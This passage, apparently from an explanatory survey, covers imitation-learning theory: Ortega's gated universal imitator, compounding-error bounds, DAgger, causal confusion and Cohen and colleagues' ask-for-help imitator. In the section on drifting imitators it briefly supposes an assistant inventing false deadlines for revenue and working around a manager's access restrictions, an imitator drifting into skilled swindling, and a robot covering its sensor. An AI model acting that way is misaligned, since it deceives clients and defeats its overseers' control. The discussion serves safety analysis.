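Retraining the model on its own wins corrects this. Each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that this retraining always converges on an optimal policy if the first policy gives every action some chance. By then the model chooses actions as a goal-driven agent would, even though it was trained only to imitate in every round.

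### Can an agent's own choice ever be evidence?

Meulemans and colleagues think an agent should treat its actions as interventions only if it is not part of the world it predicts. Their own agent cooperates with an identical copy because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. If it ignored that evidence, it would predict the copy less accurately.

The disagreement depends on where the action comes from. An imitator's guess about the prize comes from a random draw unrelated to the boxes, while a decision to cooperate comes from the same program the copy is running. An agent with an accurate model of itself could tell these cases apart and would not treat its guess as evidence of where the prize is. Ortega's rule doesn't require such a model, but it discards the real information that an agent's action gives about its copies.

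Meulemans and colleagues point out that when an agent counts its own actions as evidence, a dogmatic prior can also trap it in its habits by a different route. The agent could take any departure from those habits as a sign that it lives in a world with little reward.

### A random gate between watching and acting

Ortega and Daniel Braun had earlier worked on the update rule in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) and *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), which described agents whose weights change only when the environment produces an observation. But under this rule, the assistant will never learn whether to offer phone calls if only clients write to it, because programs A and B predict the clients equally well and the clients' messages can't favor either one. Earlier work typically avoided this problem by pairing each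 hypothesis about the environment with the best policy for a given objective. Learning about the environment then determined how to act, but someone had to supply the objective.

Ortega's new agent learns how to act from examples, using a random *gate* that decides who writes next. Suppose the firm's mail system tosses a coin for each complaint. The assistant replies on heads, and the employee replies on tails. The assistant must choose its reply before it learns the result of the toss.

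If the coin flip sends the complaint to the employee, her reply enters the stream as evidence. Ortega calls it a *third-party action*, an action that the agent could have been asked to take but that the world took instead. If the complaint goes to the assistant, the reply that the employee would have written is the *counterfactual action*. Nobody sees this reply, but Ortega measures the agent's performance by how closely its action matches it.

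The coin must be hidden so that the assistant can't tell in advance whose turn it is. Otherwise, the employee's replies would give the assistant no reason to reject a program that copies her whenever she writes and insults the client whenever the assistant writes, since that program predicts all her replies correctly. With the coin hidden, a program has to give one set of probabilities for the next reply, whoever writes it, and the assistant can test those probabilities against the employee's replies.

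Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation (General Audience Summary)*, compares a universal agent that acts by continuing patterns to someone learning to cook with a chef who sometimes demonstrates the next step and sometimes waits for the learner to take it. A learner who can't predict which will happen has to work out the next step every time.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

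Ortega proves that, with the gate in place, the agent's actions can differ substantially from the counterfactual ones only finitely many times.

A universal predictor's total excess loss on a stream is at most C = −ln(w), where w is the starting weight of the program that generates the stream. The employee's replies are part of the stream, so the expected sum of the KL divergences between her probabilities and the assistant's, over every occasion when she replies, is also at most C.

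The second part, which Ortega calls the *transfer lemma*, carries this limit over to the assistant's own turns. Let ρ be the chance that the gate gives a reply to the assistant, and let Δ be the divergence between the employee's probabilities and the assistant's for that reply. The value of Δ is fixed before the coin falls. On average, then, the reply adds ρΔ to the total on the assistant's turns and (1 − ρ)Δ to the total on the employee's turns. The assistant's share is always ρ/(1 − ρ) times the employee's, which gives

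expected total divergence on the assistant's turns ≤ ρ/(1 − ρ) · C.

If ρ varies from one reply to the next, the largest value of ρ/(1 − ρ) goes into the formula.

When the history fully determines what the employee would write, C also limits the expected number of wrong replies. If the assistant gives her reply probability p, the divergence is −ln(p) and the chance of a wrong reply is 1 − p, which is never larger than −ln(p). For a program with a starting weight of 2^(−20), C is 20 · ln(2), or about 13.9. The table compares this with a 5,000-bit program.

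| Chance that the assistant writes (ρ) | Most wrong replies expected, 20-bit program | Most wrong replies expected, 5,000-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 385 |
| 50% | 14 | 3,470 |
| 90% | 125 | 31,200 |
| 99% | 1,370 | 343,000 |

The more the assistant writes, the less it gets to watch, so it makes more mistakes before it has learned enough.

Real employees vary their replies, so "wrong" needs another definition. Ortega counts the turns on which the agent's probability for some set of actions differs from the demonstrator's by more than ε. The expected number of these turns is at most the total divergence divided by 2ε². With the 20-bit program, ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 693 turns.

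The bound also limits actions that the demonstrator would never take, which behavioural cloning penalises only lightly. If the assistant gives a total probability of δ to replies that the employee would never write, the divergence on that turn is at least −ln(1 − δ), which is at least δ. If the assistant invents a deadline in one email out of a hundred, each email uses up at least 0.01 of the total of 13.9, so this can continue for at most about 1,380 emails, containing about 14 false deadlines.

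This result is stronger than anything comparable for AIXI, which has no finite limit on the reward it may lose. But it is easier to prove, because copying a demonstrator who keeps giving examples is easier than finding the best policy in an unknown world. The program also has to generate everything the world writes, including clients' complaints, so for a real correspondence it would be vastly longer than the 20 bits in the example, and the bound would be correspondingly weaker. The bound also limits only the number of mistakes, not their severity, so one of the fourteen could be a message that ruins the firm after years of perfect replies.

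### Prompts the agent has never seen

Ortega uses the bound to show that the agent can learn any computable rule for turning prompts into answers. For each rule, there is a world in which the agent can learn it from a sequence of prompts. After each prompt, a coin flip determines whether the answer comes from the world or the agent. Every possible prompt appears infinitely often. But if there are infinitely many prompts, some will not have appeared yet, however long the agent has been running.

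When each prompt has a single right answer, the agent makes only finitely many mistakes, so after some point it answers every prompt correctly, including new ones. Ortega concludes that the agent must have learned the rule itself, because a memorised list of prompts and answers would not cover new prompts.

This result depends heavily on the schedule, which makes sure that every prompt comes up. The limit on mistakes applies to any prompt that comes up, repeated or not, but only to those. In a real firm, nothing ensures that every prompt will come up. If no client's lawyer has ever written in, two programs that differ only in how they answer lawyers still have the relative weights they started with. The coin may then give the first such letter to the assistant, which would have to choose between the two programs without any evidence. The theorem also doesn't give a date after which the mistakes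 are over, so nobody can watch the agent for a year and conclude that the last one has happened.

The guarantee also requires the employee to keep answering a random share of the emails indefinitely, with the assistant learning from her replies. Developers usually train an assistant on examples and then let it work alone, which takes ρ from 0 to 1. At ρ = 1 the factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

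### When watching stops helping

Ortega names two ways demonstrations can fail to carry over to the agent's own turns. One is *selection bias*, where the choice of who writes depends on what the demonstrator would have written. Suppose discounts need the employee's signature, so she answers a complaint herself whenever she means to give a discount and leaves the others to the assistant. Every reply of hers that the assistant sees contains a discount, so it learns to give discounts to the clients she leaves to it, who are exactly the ones she would not have given a discount.

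In a milder case from the non-technical summary, Ortega imagines a data stream full of easy examples and an agent that has to act mostly in hard ones. The harm depends on what share of the hard cases the agent handles. The coin may depend on anything in the visible history, so the firm could give the assistant nine out of ten letters from lawyers, and the bound would hold with a factor of 9. If the firm gave it all of them, the assistant would never see how the employee deals with lawyers.

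The other failure happens when the agent can detect whose turn it is. Suppose the mail system adds the word "AUTO" to the subject line of every complaint meant for the assistant. The program that copies the employee on her turns and insults clients on the assistant's turns is viable again, because it can use the tag to tell the turns apart. The employee never answers a tagged complaint, so none of her replies can count against the program, and the assistant's own replies are not evidence.

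The universal prior gives some protection because the extra clause about insults makes the program longer. If the clause takes 10 bits, the program has 1/1,024 of the weight of the one that only copies the employee. But as long as both programs predict the clients' reactions equally well, that ratio never falls, and the assistant keeps insulting about one client in a thousand. Without the tag, the employee's next few replies would have nearly eliminated the program.

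Developers of chat assistants avoid part of this problem by giving human-written example answers the same label as the model's own turns. The label then no longer distinguishes watching from acting, though other differences between training and use may still do so.

### Many rules at once, including reward maximisation

An agent that learns from a stream of varied examples need not end up with a single purpose. Ortega divides the possible prompts into a finite number of kinds, each with its own computable rule, and proves that the agent can learn every rule and which prompts it applies to. Ortega calls this *preference pluralism*. The email assistant might apologise for late parcels, refuse to give out other clients' details, and ask the employee before promising a refund of more than €500, without anyone having to score these habits on a single scale.

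Ortega lists rules that the agent could learn, including following a written constitution, choosing between options based on pairwise comparisons, staying within a safety constraint, and maximising reward. If a prompt describes a decision problem and its rewards, the rule can be to give the best possible plan for that problem. On such prompts the agent behaves just like a goal-driven agent. So an agent defined without a reward may still seek reward, depending on what the stream contains.

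An agent can learn deception from a stream in the same way, since deception is as computable as honesty. The agent tries to produce whatever would have come next in the stream, and nothing in the theory specifies a trusted person to imitate. If an honest employee wrote most of the replies in the stream and a swindler wrote some, a perfect imitator reproduces each person's replies in the situations where that person would have been writing.

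Ortega closes by stressing the importance of early training. A learner that has seen little can find many programs that fit its experience equally well but would act very differently. Ortega therefore recommends teaching simple, stable conventions first and building on them, as Alan Turing suggested in 1950 when he proposed educating a "child machine".

As with Solomonoff's predictor, no computer can run the full agent, and for any version that a computer could run, there is a computable interaction on which it fails. Ortega adds that a version that succeeds with every program of up to n bits must be at least roughly n bits long, so broader competence requires a bigger agent. Beyond a certain size, an agent may succeed with all programs of up to n bits even though a given system of mathematics cannot prove that it does. A developer might therefore be unable to prove formally that an agent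 is broadly competent, even when it is.

Ortega also states that the results are not safety guarantees. They limit how far the agent's actions depart from what the world would have produced, but not how much harm those actions cause. If the employee would have sent a client the wrong bank details, an assistant that sends the same details has made no mistake by this measure.

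## How small mistakes carry an imitator away from its examples

Ortega's limit on mistakes doesn't cover an imitator that learns from a fixed archive and then works alone. Its own mistakes can lead it into situations unlike any in the archive.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives an example from a racing game. A person drives around the track while a program records the screen and the steering angle, and simple regression then learns to predict the angle from the image. It predicts well, even on frames held back from training, but when it drives, it leaves the track three or four times a lap. Sooner or later it steers a little differently from the person, and the car moves away from the middle of the track. The screen now looks unlike most of the recorded frames, so another steering error becomes more likely, which can take the car still closer to the edge. The person hardly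 ever drove near the edge, so the recording has almost no examples of getting back, and recording more laps of the same good driving doesn't help.

A very skilled demonstrator can be a poor teacher because it avoids the situations that an imitator's mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained an imitator to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against obstacles because it had never seen the planner in that position.

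### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the demonstrator reaches, the imitator chooses a different action with an average probability of ε. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the argument goes roughly as follows:

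1. Until the imitator first departs from the demonstrator, it is in the demonstrator's situations. The chance that it departs at some point is therefore at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε.
2. After that, its measured error rate tells us nothing, because it may be in situations that the demonstrator never reached. At worst, every step costs 1, for a total of T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε · T, or T²ε.

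With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 1,000, the worst possible cost, so it guarantees nothing about an imitator that matches the demonstrator 99.9% of the time. If mistakes did not affect later situations, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε = 1.

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. An imitator might always get the first of 1,000 steps wrong but get the other 999 right when placed in the demonstrator's situations. Its average error in those situations is 0.001, but if the wrong first step takes it somewhere unfamiliar, it may get all 1,000 steps wrong.

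Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example from Kääriäinen, in which each output depends on the one before. An assistant that copies a client's tax status, "exempt" or "not exempt", from each invoice to the next might get it wrong one time in a thousand. Each mistake would carry over to later invoices until another mistake reversed it.

| Steps | Expected mistakes if none carried over (Tε) | Expected wrong invoices | Bound (T²ε) |
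|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

A mistake does more harm if nobody can undo it. Ross and colleagues let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. They then imagine the imitator handing over to the demonstrator one step later each time. Each extra step adds at most u times the chance of a mistake at that step, so the total extra cost is at most uTε. If the employee could repair any wrong reply at a cost of 3, the bound for 1,000 replies is 3. If one wrong reply can lose the client for good, u can be as large as 1,000, and the bound is useless again. The bound also holds only if ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitator reaches, which can't be measured from a recording of the demonstrator.

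### Asking about the imitator's own situations

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train an imitator on the demonstrator's recorded behaviour.
2. Let the imitator act, and ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each situation it reaches. In the simplest version, the imitator's actions still determine what happens next.
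3. Add her answers to all the earlier examples and train a new imitator on the whole collection.
4. Repeat, and keep the imitator that does best in testing.

When the car drifts towards the edge, the new examples include how the person would steer back. Ross and colleagues tested this in the same racing game, collecting about 1,000 answers in each round. After 15 rounds the imitator never fell off the track, while plain cloning didn't improve with more data. In the Mario game, DAgger's imitators learned to get past obstacles because their earlier versions had got stuck on them so often.

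DAgger's guarantee is roughly uTε for one of the imitators it produces, where ε is the average error of the best single policy over all the situations collected. If no policy the learner can represent handles all those situations well, ε stays high and the guarantee is weak.

Ortega's random gate has a similar effect to DAgger. The employee sometimes answers in a thread where the assistant has already made a mistake, so the assistant sees how she recovers from it. In DAgger she only has to say what she would have done, but she has to do so many times. Twenty rounds of the racing game take about 20,000 steering decisions. A demonstrator may also be unable to help safely. For example, a human driver can't safely be put into every dangerous position that a half-trained car might reach.

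The method also needs an environment that restarts. The game puts the car back on the track after a fall, but a firm can't restart its relationship with a client who has left. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that earlier formal work on imitation all relied on restarts, and they propose an imitator that doesn't need them.

Both requirements are easier to meet for language-model agents. A coding task can start again from the same files, and the demonstrator can be a stronger model that is always available. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that agents trained on an expert model's work moved further from the situations the expert had encountered as a task went on. Its remedy is to have the student model begin a task and the expert model finish it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*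 (2026) alternates between student and teacher from turn to turn, and reports consistent gains for two small software-engineering agents.

### When plain cloning is good enough

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked instead how many demonstrations an imitator needs, and their answer is much more favorable to plain cloning.

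Foster and colleagues showed that cloning's usual logarithmic loss, added up over whole demonstrations, controls the chance of departing from the demonstrator anywhere in the task, whereas older analyses controlled the error per step and then multiplied by T. Suppose the learner has N candidate policies and n complete demonstrations, and the total reward for the task lies between 0 and R. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability 1 − δ the imitator's expected reward falls short of hers by at most

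8R · ln(2N/δ) / n.

T does not appear in this bound, so with a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, the shortfall is at most 1.5% of R, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn up to 1, R grows with T, so the shortfall can grow in proportion to T, but no longer to T². In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

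A universal predictor has a similar advantage, because its total excess loss depends on the length of the demonstrator's program and not on how long the predictor reads. Both results assume realizability. Foster and colleagues also assume that N doesn't grow with T, which is reasonable for an imitator that uses one network at every step, as language models do. A demonstrator who varies her actions is harder to copy, and if every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T².

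Of the assumptions, realizability, which says that one of the available models matches the source of the text, is the most likely to fail in practice. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, found cases where it fails and training by next-token prediction picks a model whose error grows with the length of the text, even though another available model is close to the source.

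In an extreme case, one model might copy the employee almost perfectly but give zero probability to a word that she used once. Its loss on her archive is then infinite, so training rejects it and may choose a model that is worse at everything else. Even when no model gives anything zero probability, the error can grow with the length of the text.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that the examples contain enough information to avoid this growth in error, but the method that does so takes too much computation to be practical. If a method adds up a separate loss for each token, its error can grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence, even if the method queries the demonstrator as DAgger does. So asking for more answers doesn't fully make up for a model that can't represent the demonstrator.

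### Steering angles are harder than words

An imitator can choose exactly the word that the employee would have chosen, but it will almost never match a driver's steering angle exactly, even if it is always within a hundredth of a degree. If any difference counts as a mistake, ε is 1 and the bounds above are useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. In their examples, the error in use is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This growth happens even in machines where a disturbance would die away if nobody touched the controls.

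The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections keep her own machine steady but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which machine the imitator has. Leaving the controls alone would be safe on either machine but would imitate the experts poorly. Any imitator that copies the recordings well will destabilise one of the two machines. The result also covers methods that infer a reward from the recordings, and even methods that know the true reward, as long as they can't experiment on the machine.

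Simchowitz and colleagues show that an imitator's small mistakes can grow exponentially when its actions vary smoothly with the current situation and depend on nothing earlier. More complex policies can avoid this growth, and plain cloning can work when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the machine being controlled is itself unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can always avoid exponential growth.

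One popular remedy is *action chunking*, in which a robot commits to several actions at a time. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), errors that could grow as 2^T over T steps grow at most roughly as (k + 1)^(T/k) with chunks of k actions, provided the imitator predicts whole chunks well. For 20 steps and chunks of four, the factor falls from about a million to 3,125. A policy that acts on an older observation gets the same improvement. However, chunking doesn't teach a robot to recover from errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked errors in chunked systems and found few situations in which they reliably died out. It recommends training recovery explicitly.

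### Models that read their own mistakes

Language models have a further difficulty, because their earlier mistakes stay in the text they are continuing. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best model in the main comparison, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

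To test whether the models' own errors were to blame, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history with a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate after a long history of correct answers, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. We would expect this from an imitator, since a page of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum.

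Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made them aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. But these models also could not see their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing earlier turns from the history helped ordinary models too, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself prevented the effect.

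### Copying the wrong cause

An imitator can also predict the demonstrator correctly for the wrong reason. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driving well, because the light is on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking. On the road, the imitator waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only when it brakes. An imitator that can't see the dashboard drives better, because it has to watch for pedestrians.

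De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen. An imitator that could see the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that couldn't, but it played worse. They also reproduce results from a realistic driving simulator, where an imitator that saw the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't. When driving, however, the imitator that saw the path covered only about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

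*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common form of the problem, in which the imitator repeats its own last action. If a driver switches between braking and not braking once in every hundred frames, the rule "do what you did in the last frame" matches the recording 99% of the time, but a car that follows it from a standstill with the brake on never moves.

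A low ε therefore doesn't show that the imitator has learned what the driver responds to. The most direct test is to switch the light on or off and see whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act on any subset of its inputs. They found the right subset either by asking the expert about situations where the subsets led to the most different actions, or by having the network act on different subsets and comparing the rewards. Asking the expert in this way took far fewer questions than DAgger.

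Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate problem or another result of the imitator's actions changing the situations it faces. Either way, asking the demonstrator what to do in those situations helps, but it takes a lot of work. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that a less laborious fix for one form of the problem works for another, and describes every form as unsolved.

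### Is a drifting imitator dangerous?

A car that drifts off the track fails because it has lost the ability to drive well, whereas the cleaning robot that covers its dirt sensor keeps all its skill and uses it for something its designers didn't want.

Incompetent failure can still kill people, as the racing car's drift could if it happened on a motorway instead of in a game. Such failure can also be hard to notice, since an invoice with the wrong tax status looks much like a correct one. But leaving the road isn't the car's goal, so it has no reason to stop somebody from taking the wheel. As its behaviour gets worse, it also becomes less likely to achieve anything complicated.

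A goal-driven agent can correct its course. If the revenue-driven email assistant offends a client, it can predict that she will leave, and it can look for a reply that keeps her, even if no employee was ever in that position to give it an example. To do this, it needs good predictions about what will follow from each reply, since knowing the reward isn't enough by itself, as Simchowitz and colleagues' result shows. However, the skill that prevents drift also makes a wrong goal more dangerous. The assistant corrects towards revenue, so the reply it finds may be the false deadline, and if a manager restricts its access to the mail system, it may treat that as one more obstacle to get around.

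This contrast is clearest for an imitator with a single demonstrator. A language model learned from many people, so when a conversation stops looking like one person's work, it may start to look like another's. Suppose the email assistant has by chance sent two false claims in the same thread. Swindlers write such threads much more often than honest employees do, so a model that predicts well may continue as a skilled swindler would. An imitator whose examples include people who were good at doing harm can therefore drift into competent failure without having a goal of its own.

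## An imitator that asks for help when its models disagree

An imitator drifts when it keeps acting in situations that its examples don't cover. If it could recognize those situations, it could hand them to the demonstrator. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that does this in an environment that never resets, even during training, and where a single mistake can be irreversible. They point out that simulated practice wouldn't prepare an imitator to email a software company's clients, because no simulation could anticipate everything the clients need.

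There is no separate training phase. The imitator starts out knowing nothing, so it asks for help often at first and less as it learns. The demonstrator may choose randomly between replies, and her habits may change over time in any way. Cohen and colleagues assume only that her policy is on the imitator's list of candidate models. The list can be infinite, and it could contain every policy that a program can compute, weighted by program length.

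### Taking the lowest probability

At each step the imitator does four things:

1. It updates the posterior weight of every model. Only the demonstrator's own actions count as evidence about her.
2. It ranks the models by weight and forms a *top set*. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a small positive number, and the set never holds more than 1/α models.
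3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

In symbols, if h is the history and the minimum runs over the top set,

P(imitator takes action a itself) = min π(a | h),

θ = 1 − Σ min π(a | h), summed over all actions,

where θ is the chance of asking.

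Suppose the email assistant has two models of the employee, she has two possible replies to a complaint, and α is 0.1.

| | Weight | Phone call | Discount | Ask her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 90% | 10% | |
| Model B | 0.4 | 50% | 50% | |
| Assistant | | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Both models are in the top set, because B's weight of 0.4 is more than 0.1 times the total. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models, offer a phone call 74% of the time and never ask for help. This imitator acts on its own only to the extent that the models agree, and asks for help the rest of the time.

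If the assistant asks and the employee offers a phone call, A's weight rises to 0.73. After four such answers in a row, B's weight is about 0.06, so B leaves the top set and the assistant stops asking. If B is the true model, the employee will offer four phone calls in a row by chance one time in sixteen. The assistant would then offer phone calls 90% of the time forever, with no further answers to correct it. With α = 0.001, removing B would take twelve phone calls in a row, which has a chance of one in 4,096 if B is true. A smaller α is safer but makes the assistant ask for longer.

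The rule also handles a case that Ortega's bound left open, in which two models differ only in how they answer lawyers and no lawyer has yet written. Suppose both models are in the top set when the first letter arrives, and one would certainly forward it while the other would certainly reply. Each action's lowest probability across the set is then zero, so the assistant is certain to ask.

### The five theorems

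Let w be the starting weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. A single large number appears in most of the bounds:

s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

**Asking becomes rare.** The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most s, so θ must shrink towards zero, but the imitator may never stop asking altogether. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and keep asking after that. The bound uses θ³ because Bayesian learning limits the squared disagreement between models on the answers the imitator receives, which contributes two factors of θ, and the imitator receives an answer only with probability θ, which contributes the third.

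The true model always stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If model B above is the true model, its starting weight of 0.4 makes this bound 75% when α is 0.1 and 99.75% when α is 0.001. The proof uses one divided by the true model's weight, which never rises on average. This value starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α, meaning the weight has fallen to α, is at most α/w.

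**The imitator converges to the demonstrator.** If the truth stays in the top set, the gap between the imitator's own probabilities and the demonstrator's never exceeds θ. The sum of the cubed gaps is therefore finite too, with an expected value of at most s/(1 − α/w).

**Whole histories stay similar.** The KL divergence from the imitator's history to the one the demonstrator would have produced grows no faster than t^(2/3), again if the truth stays in the top set. Over 1,000 times as many steps, this limit rises about 100-fold, so the limit on the average divergence per step falls to about a tenth.

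**Unlikely events stay unlikely.** Take any event within the first t steps. Let P be its probability when the imitator acts, counting only the cases where the truth stays in the top set, and let p be its probability when the demonstrator acts throughout. Then

P · exp( −(t²s/P)^(1/3) ) ≤ p.

As p goes to zero, P must go to zero as well, though far more slowly.

The theorems are useful only together, because an imitator could satisfy the first by never asking for help, and could match the demonstrator perfectly by always asking.

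The last two theorems share a mechanism. Suppose model A is true, so the employee gives a discount 10% of the time. The assistant gives one by its own choice 10% of the time. It also asks her 40% of the time, and a tenth of her answers are discounts, which adds 4%. The total, 14%, is 1.4 times her rate. In general, while the true model is in the top set, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator. This factor approaches 1 as asking becomes rare.

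Both theorems also require the world to be *fair*, meaning it responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. If clients respond more coldly to the assistant than they would to the employee saying the same thing, copying her words will not reproduce her results.

### When harm has no upper limit

Ross and Bagnell assumed that no step costs more than 1, and other work on imitation puts a similar ceiling on loss. Cohen and colleagues want a guarantee that holds without one, because in the real world things can always get worse. (They quote Theon Greyjoy, from *Game of Thrones*, on this.)

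A low error rate doesn't guarantee a low expected loss unless there is a ceiling on what a mistake can cost. If an assistant makes a €10 mistake in one email out of a thousand, the expected loss is one cent per email. If it instead sends the whole client database to a competitor at the same rate, and each such mistake costs €50 million, the expected loss is €50,000 per email.

Cohen and colleagues argue that how rarely a demonstrator does something can be evidence of how harmful it would be. People tolerate a one-in-ten chance of some misfortunes, but in a world largely run by people, most truly devastating events have a probability below 1%. If a careful demonstrator does something only once in a billion times, it may be that rare because it would be ruinous. Raising its probability to 1% should therefore worry us much more than raising another event's from 1% to 2%, although both increases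 are about one percentage point. If the demonstrator would never do it, her reason for avoiding it might be arbitrarily strong.

The imitator handles this last case very well. If the employee would never take an action, the true model gives it a probability of zero. As long as the true model is in the top set, the action's lowest probability in that set is also zero, so the assistant won't take it by its own choice, and the employee won't choose it when asked. The assistant can take such an action only if the true model has left the top set. The chance of that ever happening is at most α/w, regardless of the size of the harm or the length of time.

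Behavioural cloning has no such protection, because it minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction to the one that the fourth theorem limits.

### Three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. An employee chooses restaurants for three clients by deciding yes or no on four features: plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and looking good on Instagram. For each client and feature, she says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The imitator doesn't know these twelve probabilities, so it has 3¹², or 531,441, models of her.

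Clients leave if the recommendations they receive are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. A client who always wants a restaurant with a Michelin star therefore leaves after a single recommendation without one.

With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator ran 20 times for 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps each. On average, three steps in eight brought a request, or about 12,300 requests per run. The imitator asked the employee an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, or on about 4% of requests, and no client ever left.

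The imitator was extremely cautious. After 1,000 steps in one run, the leading model for the second client assigned a probability of 2/9 to one combination of features. Another model, with about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight, assigned it 1/9. That model was still in the top set, so the imitator used the lower probability, 1/9.

If all the models start with equal weight, α/w is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The imitator therefore had at most a one-in-190-million chance of ever choosing, on its own, a restaurant without a star for a client whose employee always insisted on one. This is a strong result, but the example favors the method. The true model is on the list by construction, and the twelve numbers can be learned separately, so the imitator never has to handle half a million models one by one.

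### How much the guarantee is worth

The other bounds are far weaker. In the travel agency, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the first theorem does not rule out the imitator asking for help at every one of its 32,768 steps. In the experiment, it asked at 1.5% of them.

The fifth theorem is no more useful for events that are rare but possible. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, s is about 4.8 × 10¹². Over 1,000 steps, the theorem rules nothing out unless the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is below e^(−1,690,000), and any event that an employer worries about is either more likely than that or has probability zero.

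These numbers grow quickly for more complicated demonstrators. If the designer sets α at a tenth of w, s grows with 1/w⁴. For a 20-bit program and two actions, s is about 6 × 10²⁸. Ortega's limit on mistakes, by contrast, grows only in proportion to the program's length. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it. They suggest first letting the demonstrator choose every action for a while. Whenever her action rules out half of the remaining models, the weight of the true one roughly doubles, so a short period of watching could raise w a lot.

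Choosing α is also difficult. It should be a few orders of magnitude below w, but w is the starting weight of an unknown policy, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating it. If α is larger than w, the limit α/w is above 1 and provides no guarantee.

Realizability is the hardest assumption to meet. The assistant asks for help only when the models in its top set disagree. If the true policy isn't on the list, those models can come to agree with one another and all be wrong, and the assistant will then stop asking. Cohen and colleagues accept that no computational model will match a real person exactly. They think it plausible that an imitator would still be safe if its best approximation of the demonstrator rarely caused the bad event, but they haven't proved it.

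Adding more models makes it more likely that one of them is true. But the weights must add up to one, so each model tends to start with a smaller weight, which means a smaller α and more questions. If the list included every computable policy, no computer could run the imitator. Cohen and colleagues point out that restricting the list to fast programs would make the imitator computable, but it would still be far from practical, because there are 2^5,000 strings of 5,000 bits.

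Even a perfect version would copy the demonstrator's harmful mistakes, as any accurate imitator does. Asking for help also takes time, and a driver can't stop to consider a question while the car is skidding. The theorems assume that the situation doesn't change before she answers.

### A formal solution to the inner alignment problem?

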